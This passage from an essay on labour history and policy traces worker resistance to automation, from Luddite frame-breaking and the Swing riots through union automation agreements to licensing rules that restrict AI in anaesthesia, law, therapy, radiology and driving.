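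Frame-breaking also dealt with the problem Olson described. Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so a strike could fail because some of them kept working. Breaking a frame stopped the work whether or not its user supported the strike. The method sometimes worked. After the first attacks in March 1811, a public meeting in Nottingham condemned the violence but resolved to restore the old rates, and the knitters calmed down for a while. Later agreements collapsed because some employers broke them, and frame-breaking resumed.

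Some attacks did aim to stop the machines, and Hobsbawm accepted this. In April 1826, during a slump, handloom weavers in Lancashire destroyed about 1,000 power looms in three days. It is also hard to see the croppers as bargaining over pay, because shearing frames would leave them little work. They might have bargained over compensation. The historian E. P. Thompson recorded a proposal to tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and use the money to support displaced men, but nothing came of it.

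At Bulwell the attackers picked out the new wide frames, so Hobsbawm went too far when he wrote that the East Midlands attacks of 1811–12 were not directed against new machinery at all. His reading fits the knitters' demands about pay and apprentices well but the Yorkshire croppers badly. Still, the croppers objected to particular machines that did their own work, and there is little sign that they minded machinery in general.

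### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The largest wave of machine-breaking came later, in farming. Threshing separates grain from its husk, and labourers did it by hand through the winter, when it provided up to half of their income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 a group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers in the Elham Valley in Kent warned farmers to stop using the machines, then broke the machines of those who refused. A local court, afraid of reprisals, gave the first men it tried four days in jail. Griffin argues that labourers elsewhere took this as approval. Unrest spread across 45 counties. Protesters sent threatening letters signed "Swing", committed arson and demanded higher wages. Courts eventually passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out, most of them for arson.

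In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) examined 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to test whether threshing machines caused the riots or the two just happened to occur in the same places. They located the machines by searching 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale with a machine, and by reading official surveys of agriculture. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without.

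That difference does not prove that the machines caused the unrest. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or places with machines may have had other problems. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but was unrelated to labourers' discontent, and chose soil type. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil. Parishes entirely on heavy clay had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy clay, and fewer than half as many riots. Before 1830, soil made no clear difference to unrest.

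This is good evidence that threshing machines caused riots, provided that soil affected the riots only through the machines. That would not hold if, for example, some hardship in 1830 hit wheat-growing parishes harder. Caprettini and Voth checked several other factors, including population density, poor relief and the share of people working in agriculture, and found that none was linked to soil.

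The size of the effect is less certain. The average parish had 0.3 riots. A simple comparison gives roughly 0.4 extra riots for each recorded machine, and the soil method gives more than six. The higher figure is hard to take literally because most machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, six riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3.

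Machines were linked to far fewer riots where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, which left labourers with no other way to support themselves. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as tentative, but the first fits what happened with the telephone operators, who also had other work available.

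According to Hobsbawm, threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale after the 1830 riots. He thought the riots might have been the most effective machine-breaking of all, but could not say how much was due to the rioters and how much to farmers who had never much wanted the machines. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued that threshing machines were barely profitable and that farmers gained by giving the work to men who would otherwise be half-starved and doing useless jobs. If Cobbett was right about the profits, the riots got rid of a machine that many farmers could easily do without. Attacks on cloth-finishing machines in Wiltshire in 1802 also delayed the machines' spread, but only for some years.

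### Support outside their own districts

Evidence of English public opinion in 1812 is indirect because there were no polls. Hobsbawm claimed "overwhelming sympathy" for machine-breakers in all parts of the population and pointed out that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on a Luddite, although many small employers must have known who they were. Fear could also explain this silence, since one of the county's MPs told the Commons that threatening letters had deterred witnesses. In Yorkshire, where the authorities offered a reward and a pardon, an accomplice gave evidence against Horsfall's killers.

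Other evidence of local support is stronger. Manufacturers in Rossendale, in Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them. In 1830 some Wiltshire farmers put their threshing machines outside for the crowd to destroy. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates because so many had advised farmers to stop using the machines. Small employers often had reason to dislike machines, because machines helped their larger competitors.

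All these examples come from districts where the machines were in dispute. Further away, the Luddites had few prominent defenders. Byron was one, according to King's Collections, an online exhibition from King's College London, which quotes his worry that a colleague would think him "half a frame-breaker". Most of the other politicians who opposed the 1812 bill objected to hanging and wanted an inquiry into the distress, not restrictions on the machines. Even Cobbett, who had a large working-class readership, told the Luddites in 1816 that there could be no solid objection to machinery. He later changed his mind about threshing machines. According to Hansard, one speaker for the bill was "quite confident" that the people supported it, but he offered no evidence.

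### Whether the workers were wrong about their own interests

In the Lords debate, the Lord Chancellor said that the frame-breakers misunderstood their own interests, since improved machines benefited them. The Earl of Lauderdale, who wanted an inquiry before any new law, agreed on this point and said that such improvements created more demand for labour "in a very short time".

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. The earlier period is called the Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, who described workers' poverty in the 1840s. Allen's explanation is that new technology raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved and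 invested much of those profits, and once there was enough capital to match the technology, wages grew along with output.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer data and found a smaller gap. Output per worker rose 38 percent over the same 60 years, while real wages rose about 18 percent. He also disputed that workers' share of national income fell. That share depends on how wages compare with the prices of everything the country produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Workers spent much of their pay on food, so their living standards could lag behind output per worker even while their share of income held steady. He argued that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did.

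Other estimates show larger wage gains. Gregory Clark puts the rise in real wages from 1780 to 1840 at 46.5 percent, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35 percent. Allen and Crafts both reject Clark's wage series, and Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes average real wages from 1770 to 1840 as flat. The dispute is unresolved, but it has limited bearing on how to judge the Luddites. On Allen's figures, a cropper aged 30 in 1812 would have been 58 before average wages began to keep up with output. On Clark's figures, the average worker gained much sooner, but that average includes people in growing trades and is a poor guide to how a man fared when his trade was disappearing.

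The Lord Chancellor was wrong in the croppers' case. In an 1817 petition, they reported that about a third of the 3,378 men in the trade had no work and fewer than a quarter had full employment. They had reason to exaggerate, and trade was poor that year, but machines had by then spread quickly through the Yorkshire mills. Cotton handloom weavers' pay fell by more than half between 1805 and 1830. Much of that fall came before power looms were common, as untrained workers crowded into the trade. The weavers had campaigned for apprenticeship rules to prevent this.

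Lauderdale was right about some trades. When spinning machines appeared in Lancashire in the late 1760s, workers burned them, but the cotton industry grew so fast that displaced spinners soon found other work. The framework knitters are the hardest case to judge. Wide frames let employers pay less, but the trade had also lost much of its export market, which breaking frames could not restore.

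## Unions that accepted machines in return for payment

The proposed tax of sixpence a yard on machine-finished cloth would have compensated Yorkshire's croppers, but nobody agreed to pay it. In the twentieth century, some unions secured written agreements that gave them compensation in return for no longer blocking a machine. Such agreements are uncommon because workers usually lose their bargaining power once the machines are running. Musicians, printers and dockworkers all sought payment for lost work, and what they got depended mainly on whether employers could manage without them during negotiations.

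### Musicians

Large American cinemas employed orchestras to accompany silent films until recorded sound replaced the musicians in the late 1920s. A strike would have done little, because cinema owners were already trying to do without the orchestras. The musicians' union, the American Federation of Musicians, appealed to audiences instead. From October 1929 it ran advertisements showing a robot playing a harp, in which it argued that a machine could not be an artist. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) reports that the campaign ran in 617 newspapers and eventually cost about $1.1 million. The union invited readers to join a Music Defense League, and by March 1930 it claimed that the league had 1,785,229 members.

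People who joined did not have to avoid sound films, which continued to draw audiences. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, wrote that the recorded music was as good as most local orchestras had been. The union argued that recorded music was worse than live music, but cinemagoers could judge that for themselves. The union also had nothing to offer cinema owners in a bargain, because it wanted the orchestras back and owners no longer needed them. By the end of 1931, more than 80 percent of cinema musicians were out of work, although the Depression was also under way.

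The union had more power over record companies, which could not make new orchestral records without its members. On 1 August 1942 its next president, James Petrillo, banned members from recording. He wanted the companies to pay a royalty on records into a union fund, arguing that records were replacing live musicians. The companies sold stockpiled recordings, reissued old ones and had singers record with vocal groups instead of bands. Decca agreed to pay after 13 months, and Capitol soon afterwards. The National War Labor Board ordered the union to end the ban, and President Roosevelt asked it to comply, but it refused. In November 1944 RCA Victor and Columbia, whose rivals had been selling new records for a year, accepted similar terms.

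In 1947 the federal Taft–Hartley Act barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. After a second recording ban in 1948, the union and the record companies created a fund under an independent trustee, which spent the royalties on hiring musicians for free public concerts. The fund did not bring back steady jobs, and the money did not go to the people who had played on the records. In the 1950s recording musicians in Los Angeles rebelled over this and formed a rival union. Instrumentalists also lost ground to singers, who had been able to record during the first ban and became the stars of popular music. That ban was only partly responsible, since wartime call-ups and petrol rationing also hurt the big bands.

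### New York's newspaper printers

The men who set type for New York's newspapers belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. A newspaper can't sell yesterday's edition, so even a short stoppage was expensive. The historian Freeman writes in *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2021) that the union had a virtual veto over automation.

In 1962 the publishers wanted to set type from punched tape produced elsewhere, which would require fewer printers. Local 6 struck four newspapers that December, and other publishers locked out their staff. The dispute lasted 114 days. Typographers across the country voted by 62,913 to 21,869 to give 3 percent of their earnings to the union's strike fund (Sherman 2012, *The Long Goodbye*). The vote bound all of them to pay, which solved the free-rider problem Olson described.

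The settlement let publishers use the tape within strict limits and barred them from laying anyone off because of it. Printers also got a raise of $12.63 a week and a promised share of the savings. The union could use that promise to block new machines. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the savings on wages, and Time's *Unions* reports that the publisher gave up the computer.

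Four of the city's seven daily newspapers disappeared within about four years of the strike, eliminating jobs in every department. The strike probably brought some of the closures forward. The settlement added about $1.26 million to the annual payroll of the *Herald Tribune*, which had lost 92,000 in daily circulation by the time it reappeared. The writer Tom Wolfe, who worked there, told Sherman that a stubborn union had killed the four papers, but one was already losing money, and television was taking readers and advertising from them all.

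By 1974 the printers' position was much weaker. During a dispute that year, managers at the *Daily News* published the paper without them. The union then signed an eleven-year contract that let the *Daily News* and the *New York Times* automate without limit. In return, the papers guaranteed jobs for life to their regular printers and substitutes. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts their number at 1,785, including 810 at the *Times*. Each printer also got six months of paid leave, and those who agreed to retire got $2,500. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

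The publishers offered this much even though they could print without the union. One likely reason is that the guarantee would cost them less each year as printers retired, while the savings from automation would continue. The *Times* set its last issue in hot metal in July 1978.

### Wapping, 1986

London's newspaper printers had similar power over daily production, but they got no such agreement. Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, owned *The Times*, *The Sunday Times*, *The Sun* and the *News of the World*. It secretly equipped a new printing plant at Wapping, two miles from the old offices around Fleet Street. On 24 January 1986 about 5,500 of its workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them all. They held out for 54 weeks, according to *The Wapping Dispute* by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation.

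Union leaders dispute the common criticism that the unions were defeated because they refused to accept new technology. In History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011), a record of a meeting about the strike, they say they had been negotiating over new machinery and were willing to move to Wapping, while Murdoch kept the talks going until his plant was ready. The terms on offer included a legally enforceable ban on strikes and immediate dismissal for anyone who broke it. The socialist newspaper Morning Star quotes advice from the company's solicitors that the cheapest way to remove the workforce was to dismiss people during a strike. These are the losing side's accounts, but the solicitors' advice is good evidence that the company had at least considered a mass dismissal before the strike.

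The unions' leaders also admitted serious mistakes. Brenda Dean, who led the largest print union, said local officials had blocked an earlier plan to end casual labour because they believed no paper could appear without them. The print unions had also poached members from the electricians' union, whose members later helped to run the presses at Wapping. Murdoch hired a haulage firm to deliver the papers, so railway workers could not stop them, and offered journalists £2,000 and private health insurance to move. By the time the printers went on strike, they had already lost the power to stop the papers from coming out.

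Members voted down offers of redundancy money during the strike. According to *Fatally Divided?*, the executive of Dean's union voted 23 to 9 to end the dispute on 5 February 1987.

### The Pacific dockworkers' agreement of 1960

Dockworkers on the American Pacific coast bargained while employers still needed them. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had strict rules about how many men had to handle each load. The employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, wanted to remove these rules so that its members could use new machinery.

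PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. The union kept the right to challenge unsafe work and "speed up", meaning an onerous individual workload. In return, employers promised to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

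The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income and paid for other benefits, including early retirement. The guarantee applied only if the new methods reduced a man's hours, not if poor trade did. It covered "present fully registered" men and clerks, a group that would shrink as they retired or died. Casual workers and partially registered men got no guarantee. If a local union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual payment.

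The employers' use of the agreement disappointed the union for the first few years. Air Freight News reports that the union accused them of increasing workloads without buying machines, and in 1963 it demanded that they mechanise faster. Business was good, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the income guarantee was hardly needed. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the fund still held $13 million in 1966, and the union paid it out in $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time men.

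Members' support for the agreements fell as containers spread. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group critical of the union's leaders, reports that members ratified the 1960 agreement by two to one and its 1966 successor by only seven to five. The next negotiations led to a strike that closed the ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. The principle of guaranteed pay survived, and PMA (2025) describes a guaranteed weekly income for eligible registered dockworkers who cannot get full-time work, including those who lose work to technology.

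### The East Coast strike of 2024 and the contract that followed

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union that represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, has long taken a direct share of the gains from containers. Since 1960 shipping companies have paid a royalty of $1 a ton on containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack, and they added two more of the same size in the 1970s. The money now pays for cash benefits and health care. After a strike in 1964, New York employers also guaranteed 1,600 hours of pay a year to men who regularly reported for work.

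In October 2024 the ILA struck for three days. The two sides agreed on wages but left automation for later talks. Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday* reports that the union wanted to end the use of semi-automated cranes that stack containers, while employers said they needed these cranes to compete with foreign ports. The ILA and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), then signed an agreement that runs until 30 September 2030. These are the main terms on automation in USMX's *Master Contract* (2024):

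- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which move containers on and off ships.
- They may use remotely operated stacking cranes if a union member controls the movement of the cargo. New cranes need at least one operator per machine when a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators decide the number. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.
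- For other new technology that affects staffing or job functions, an employer must notify the union before buying it and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining disagreement before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding.
- A terminal that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. If it refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union may stop work.

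The arbitration procedure may matter more than the ban on full automation, which was already in the previous contract (S&P Global, 2023). An earlier clause ruled out semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing and worker protections (Fortune, 2024). Under the new contract, an arbitrator can settle the terms without the union's agreement, so the union can delay a machine but cannot be sure of stopping it.

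The ILA contract sets minimum staffing for new stacking cranes and leaves most other staffing numbers to negotiation. Fortune (2025) describes it more broadly, as requiring ports to hire new workers when they introduce technology. The ILA did not get rid of the cranes, but the top basic wage rose immediately from $39 to $45 an hour and will reach $63 in October 2029. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, according to ILA (2025).

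A dispute soon arose over whom the contract binds. In August 2025 the ILA sued over automated stacking cranes at Norfolk, Virginia, saying the port's operating company had installed them without consulting the union. World Port Development (2026) reports that the state port authority said it had no duty to recognise the contract because the operating company was the employer. The cranes also bring the dockworkers some money. gCaptain points out that expanding the Norfolk terminal raised its capacity by 46 percent and so increased the royalties union members receive there.

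### Hotel workers' technology clauses

UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union that includes Yale's Local 34, used the 1960 dock agreement as a model, according to The Meeting Magazines. Technology often made its members' jobs worse without eliminating them. Fortune describes an app that sent Marriott's housekeepers back and forth between floors even when nearby rooms needed cleaning.

In 2018 UNITE HERE began to negotiate clauses that cover any new technology an employer might introduce during a contract, including AI, instead of bargaining over one machine at a time. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) summarises the union's September 2026 account of the results. Employers must give up to six months' notice, explain what the technology does and negotiate before using it. Any new jobs it creates stay within the union. Employers must also pay for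 training, and workers who lose their jobs get severance pay and a right to be recalled. Marriott accepted such terms, with 165 days' notice, after a strike in 2018.

About two-thirds of UNITE HERE's members now have clauses of this kind, up from a quarter at the end of 2019. New York's hotels adopted similar terms in July 2026. The Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security* (2026) says employers there can no longer introduce technology on their own and must give 120 days' notice and bargain first.

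These figures show how many workers have a right to negotiate, not how many kept their jobs. The clauses have had an effect in some cases. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers recorded the bartending work they still had to do, and an arbitrator's awards made the machines unprofitable, according to the union. Housekeepers in Las Vegas won back the right to decide the order in which they clean rooms. Both groups still had their jobs when they complained, so the clauses have not yet been tested against a technology that eliminates most of a hotel's jobs.

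### Whether these deals sacrifice future workers

Freeman concludes that New York's unions had some success protecting their members' jobs but less success preserving such jobs for future generations. The agreements support his conclusion, since the Pacific fund covered men already registered and the printers' guarantee covered named employees. Sherman adds that the guarantee made it hard for the union to bring younger printers into the trade. Figures from Freeman, Sherman, History of Information and the TUC show that the number of jobs fell steeply in each case.

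| Workforce | Protection | Jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York dockworkers | Guaranteed pay from 1964 | 35,000 (1954) | 8,000 (1989) |
| Printers at *The New York Times* | Jobs for life from 1974 | 810 (1974) | 1 (2012) |
| News International print workers | None | 6,800 (Fleet Street) | 670 (Wapping) |

Containers did not cause all of the fall in the number of dockworkers, because the authorities had begun removing occasional workers from the register in the 1950s. Even so, the 8,000 who remained handled 50 percent more cargo than 35,000 had before.

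London's printers had no guarantee, and the next generation did not get the jobs there either. Refusing a deal saves future jobs only if the union can keep the machine out for good, and by 1974 New York's printers could no longer do that. The deals therefore gave away few jobs that the unions could have kept. But the deals also determined who shared in the savings, and people who had not yet entered the trade got nothing.

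Unions can reply that they owe most to people who have spent years learning a trade, since younger people can still choose a different one. Young women did so when dial telephones replaced operators. The reply is weaker if a machine threatens many trades at once, because young people then have fewer alternatives.

Unions can also argue that newer contracts do more for newcomers. UNITE HERE's clauses keep new kinds of jobs within the union, and the Pacific dockworkers' contract gives them the right to maintain and repair the machines. The East Coast contract is less generous to recruits. A dockworker who starts in October 2029 will earn $30 an hour while colleagues earn $63. The gap closes once the recruit has worked at least 800 hours in each of four years.

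A union can bargain directly for newcomers. In 1962 New York's construction electricians struck for eight days and won a 25-hour basic week, meant to spread the work among more people. As part of the deal they agreed to train more apprentices, and they took on 1,020 that year. More than 200 were African-American or Puerto Rican, in a trade that had mostly admitted electricians' sons. The electricians had plenty of work at the time, which made it easier to let others in. Freeman notes that many electricians worked more overtime, so the shorter week created fewer jobs than expected.

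Workers without a union can't make any of these bargains. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that unions represented 11.2 percent of American workers in 2025. The share was about 36 percent in education and libraries, but only 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance.

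## Licences and laws that reserve work for people

A licensed profession can keep a machine out without going on strike. Five kinds of rule can have this effect:

- definitions of practice, which make it illegal for anyone without a licence to do the work, including a company that uses software;
- liability rules, which let a patient or client sue a professional who relied on a machine's mistake;
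- payment codes, the lists of services that insurers pay for, which may have no entry for work that a machine does alone;
- professional standards, such as a medical society's guidance on who should perform a procedure, which hospitals often adopt as their own rules;
- laws that require a human to be present or to make the decision.

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Edoardo Campanella argued that medieval craft guilds are a better precedent for resistance to AI than the Luddites. He reasoned that workers can't smash software, and that AI is unlikely to revive trade unions because it mainly threatens white-collar workers. A town or ruler gave a guild's members the exclusive right to practise a trade there. The guild decided who could train, inspected the goods and could forbid a tool. In the seventeenth century, guilds persuaded several cities to ban a loom that wove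 many ribbons at once, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it too. Basel allowed the loom and became a centre of the ribbon trade.

Historians disagree about guilds much as sociologists disagree about professions. Stephan Epstein credited guilds with training craftsmen and spreading skills, while Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that they mainly protected their members' incomes. Campanella's comparison suits doctors and lawyers, but not programmers, who have no licence. He dismissed unions too quickly, since hotel workers have won the right to bargain over AI.

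### Anaesthesiologists and the Sedasys machine

The Sedasys machine sedated patients for colonoscopies and upper endoscopies, in which a doctor examines the gut with a camera. It gave propofol, a fast-acting drug whose label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia. Without the machine, the examining doctor could call an anaesthesiologist or have a nurse give older drugs that wear off more slowly. With it, the nurse could give propofol. Sedasys monitored the patient's breathing, blood oxygen and responses, and cut the dose at signs of trouble, but only a clinician could raise it.

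The American Society of Anesthesiologists told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, that it opposed the machine. It objected that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* (Becker's ASC). The society raised a related concern in its *Advisory on Granting Privileges for Deep Sedation to Non-Anesthesiologist Sedation Practitioners* (2010), which warns that people without anaesthesia training may not recognise when sedation is becoming general anaesthesia.

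Propofol can be dangerous. *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy* cites a review of malpractice claims from endoscopy units. More than half of the claims involved sedation that depressed the patient's breathing, and 78 percent of those involved propofol. But the claims come from a database of cases against anaesthesiologists, so they cannot show that patients are safer when an anaesthesiologist gives the drug.

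Anaesthesiologists also had a lot of money at stake. *Sedation device could replace doctors* (Americus Times-Recorder, 2015) reports that their fees could add up to $2,000 for a procedure, while Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per use. By one estimate, Americans spent $1.1 billion on anaesthesia services for colonoscopies in 2009. One anaesthesiologist, writing on the medical website KevinMD (2013), called colleagues "extremely shortsighted" for thinking they had to provide all sedation personally.

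The main trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients to the machine or to a nurse giving the older drugs. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) reports that during colonoscopies, blood oxygen fell below 90 percent for more than 15 seconds in 5 percent of the machine's patients and 15 percent of the nurses' patients. In upper endoscopies, the machine had no clear advantage in the trial's main measure of oxygen loss. Its patients also more often slipped into deeper sedation than intended. The trial did not compare the machine with anaesthesiologists, whose work it might replace.

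An advisory panel recommended approving Sedasys in 2009, but the FDA rejected it in 2010. According to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC, the agency asked for data with anaesthesiologists in the control group, a request the manufacturer said the agency had never made before. In 2013 the FDA approved the machine for relatively healthy adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was on site to respond to emergencies.

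That condition removed much of the reason to buy the machine, because a hospital still needed the expensive specialist nearby. Billing reduced the incentive further. American anaesthesiologists usually bill insurers separately, so the insurer would save their fee while the hospital paid for the machine.

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, after only a handful of hospitals had bought it. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes the company's explanation that it was concentrating on products with higher growth, and notes that it had just announced about 3,000 job cuts in medical devices. *Case study*, by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, instead blames anaesthesiologists' opposition and the narrow range of permitted uses, which left most hospitals with no financial benefit. Anaesthesiologists probably contributed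 to the failure, since they pushed for restrictive guidelines once approval looked certain. But the FDA had its own evidence that the system sedated some patients too deeply, and might have required a specialist on site anyway.

### Lawyers and legal software

American states forbid people to practise law without a licence. Lawyers justify this by saying that clients can lose a home or a court case because of bad advice, and may not discover the mistake for years. Lawyers also earn fees from wills, leases and divorce papers, which are among the easiest legal documents to automate.

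In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned the sale of *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people write legal documents. Within months the state legislature changed the law to allow such software if it carried a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. LegalZoom, which sells documents that customers complete through an online questionnaire, had a long dispute with the North Carolina State Bar. In a 2015 settlement, the company agreed to have a local lawyer review its templates. These rules delayed document software and changed how companies sold it, but did not keep it off the market.

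Rules against unauthorised practice also apply to AI. In 2023, DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece after its founder said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. Human lawyers have also been penalised for mistakes with AI. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

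There is little evidence on whether people do worse with software than with a lawyer, and many would not have a lawyer anyway. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help, or too little, with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) notes that people already use AI for legal services, tax preparation and therapy, and that state legislators are deciding which professional tasks AI may perform.

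### Therapists and the Illinois law

In August 2025, Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets professionals use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they need the client's written consent if the AI works from a recorded session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

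The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The Act also protects therapists from a cheap competitor, and the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported it.

The evidence on safety is mixed. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 106 people used Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and their symptoms of depression fell by 51 percent on average, a larger improvement than among 104 people on a waiting list. But the trial lasted only weeks, staff monitored the conversations, and it did not compare the program with a therapist. Parents have also sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. Those cases involve general or companion chatbots, and Newsday reports that many state laws on AI therapy do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a law can therefore block a program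 that clinicians have designed and tested, while people in distress continue to confide in chatbots that were not built for therapy.

Other states have followed Illinois. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) counts five new laws, beyond those Illinois and Nevada passed in 2025, and finds that the bans rely largely on states' power to license mental health professionals. Colorado's law took effect in August. Maine's resembles the Illinois rule that only a licensed professional may deliver therapy, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). Quartz (2026) explains that Utah's 2025 law instead lets mental health chatbots talk to people if the chatbots disclose that they are software and keep users' information private.

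### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would do the job better within five years. But in 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research group with ties to the profession, counted 37,482 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023 and projected about 47,000 by 2055 even if the number of training places stopped growing.

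Pay has risen too. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, puts the average at $571,000 in 2025 and reports growing demand. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners but do not interpret the images, so the shortage suggests high demand for scans but provides little evidence about whether AI can read them.

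Licensing explains part of this. American rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, so a hospital can't leave the job to software. Demand for scans has also grown, and early AI tools did only part of the work, while some added to it. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check each of its findings.

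Radiologists have mostly adopted AI instead of opposing it, which was easy while they had more than enough work. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) sees little reason for radiologists to keep repetitive tasks that AI does reliably, but warns that they must understand a task well enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

The Swedish MASAI trial suggests how much work AI could take over. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but in this trial of more than 100,000 women, AI selected low-risk scans for a single reader. This cut the reading work by 44 percent, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common than under the usual system. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test AI working alone.

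If regulators let AI read scans by itself, radiologists will have more reason to resist. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the breast radiologist Wendie Berg warns that autonomous AI could sharply change incomes in her field, because employers now pay mainly by the amount of work done.

### Drivers and a law requiring a person in the vehicle

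Anyone who passes a test can get a truck driver's licence, and the profession doesn't control the test, so drivers' unions have asked for new laws. The Teamsters union campaigned in California for a law requiring a trained human operator in every heavy autonomous truck. The legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union argued that a person on board could deal with emergencies, and said it also wanted to protect jobs. A compulsory operator would cancel most of the saving in wages, as the on-site specialist did with Sedasys.

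The best available safety record is for robotaxis. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so figures from older miles may not apply to the current system.

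On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, and the state complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

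The crash record and the ban are compatible. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads. A car can also be safer than a person on average while repeatedly failing in one situation. The record also covers too few miles to judge the risk of death with much confidence. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three over that distance.

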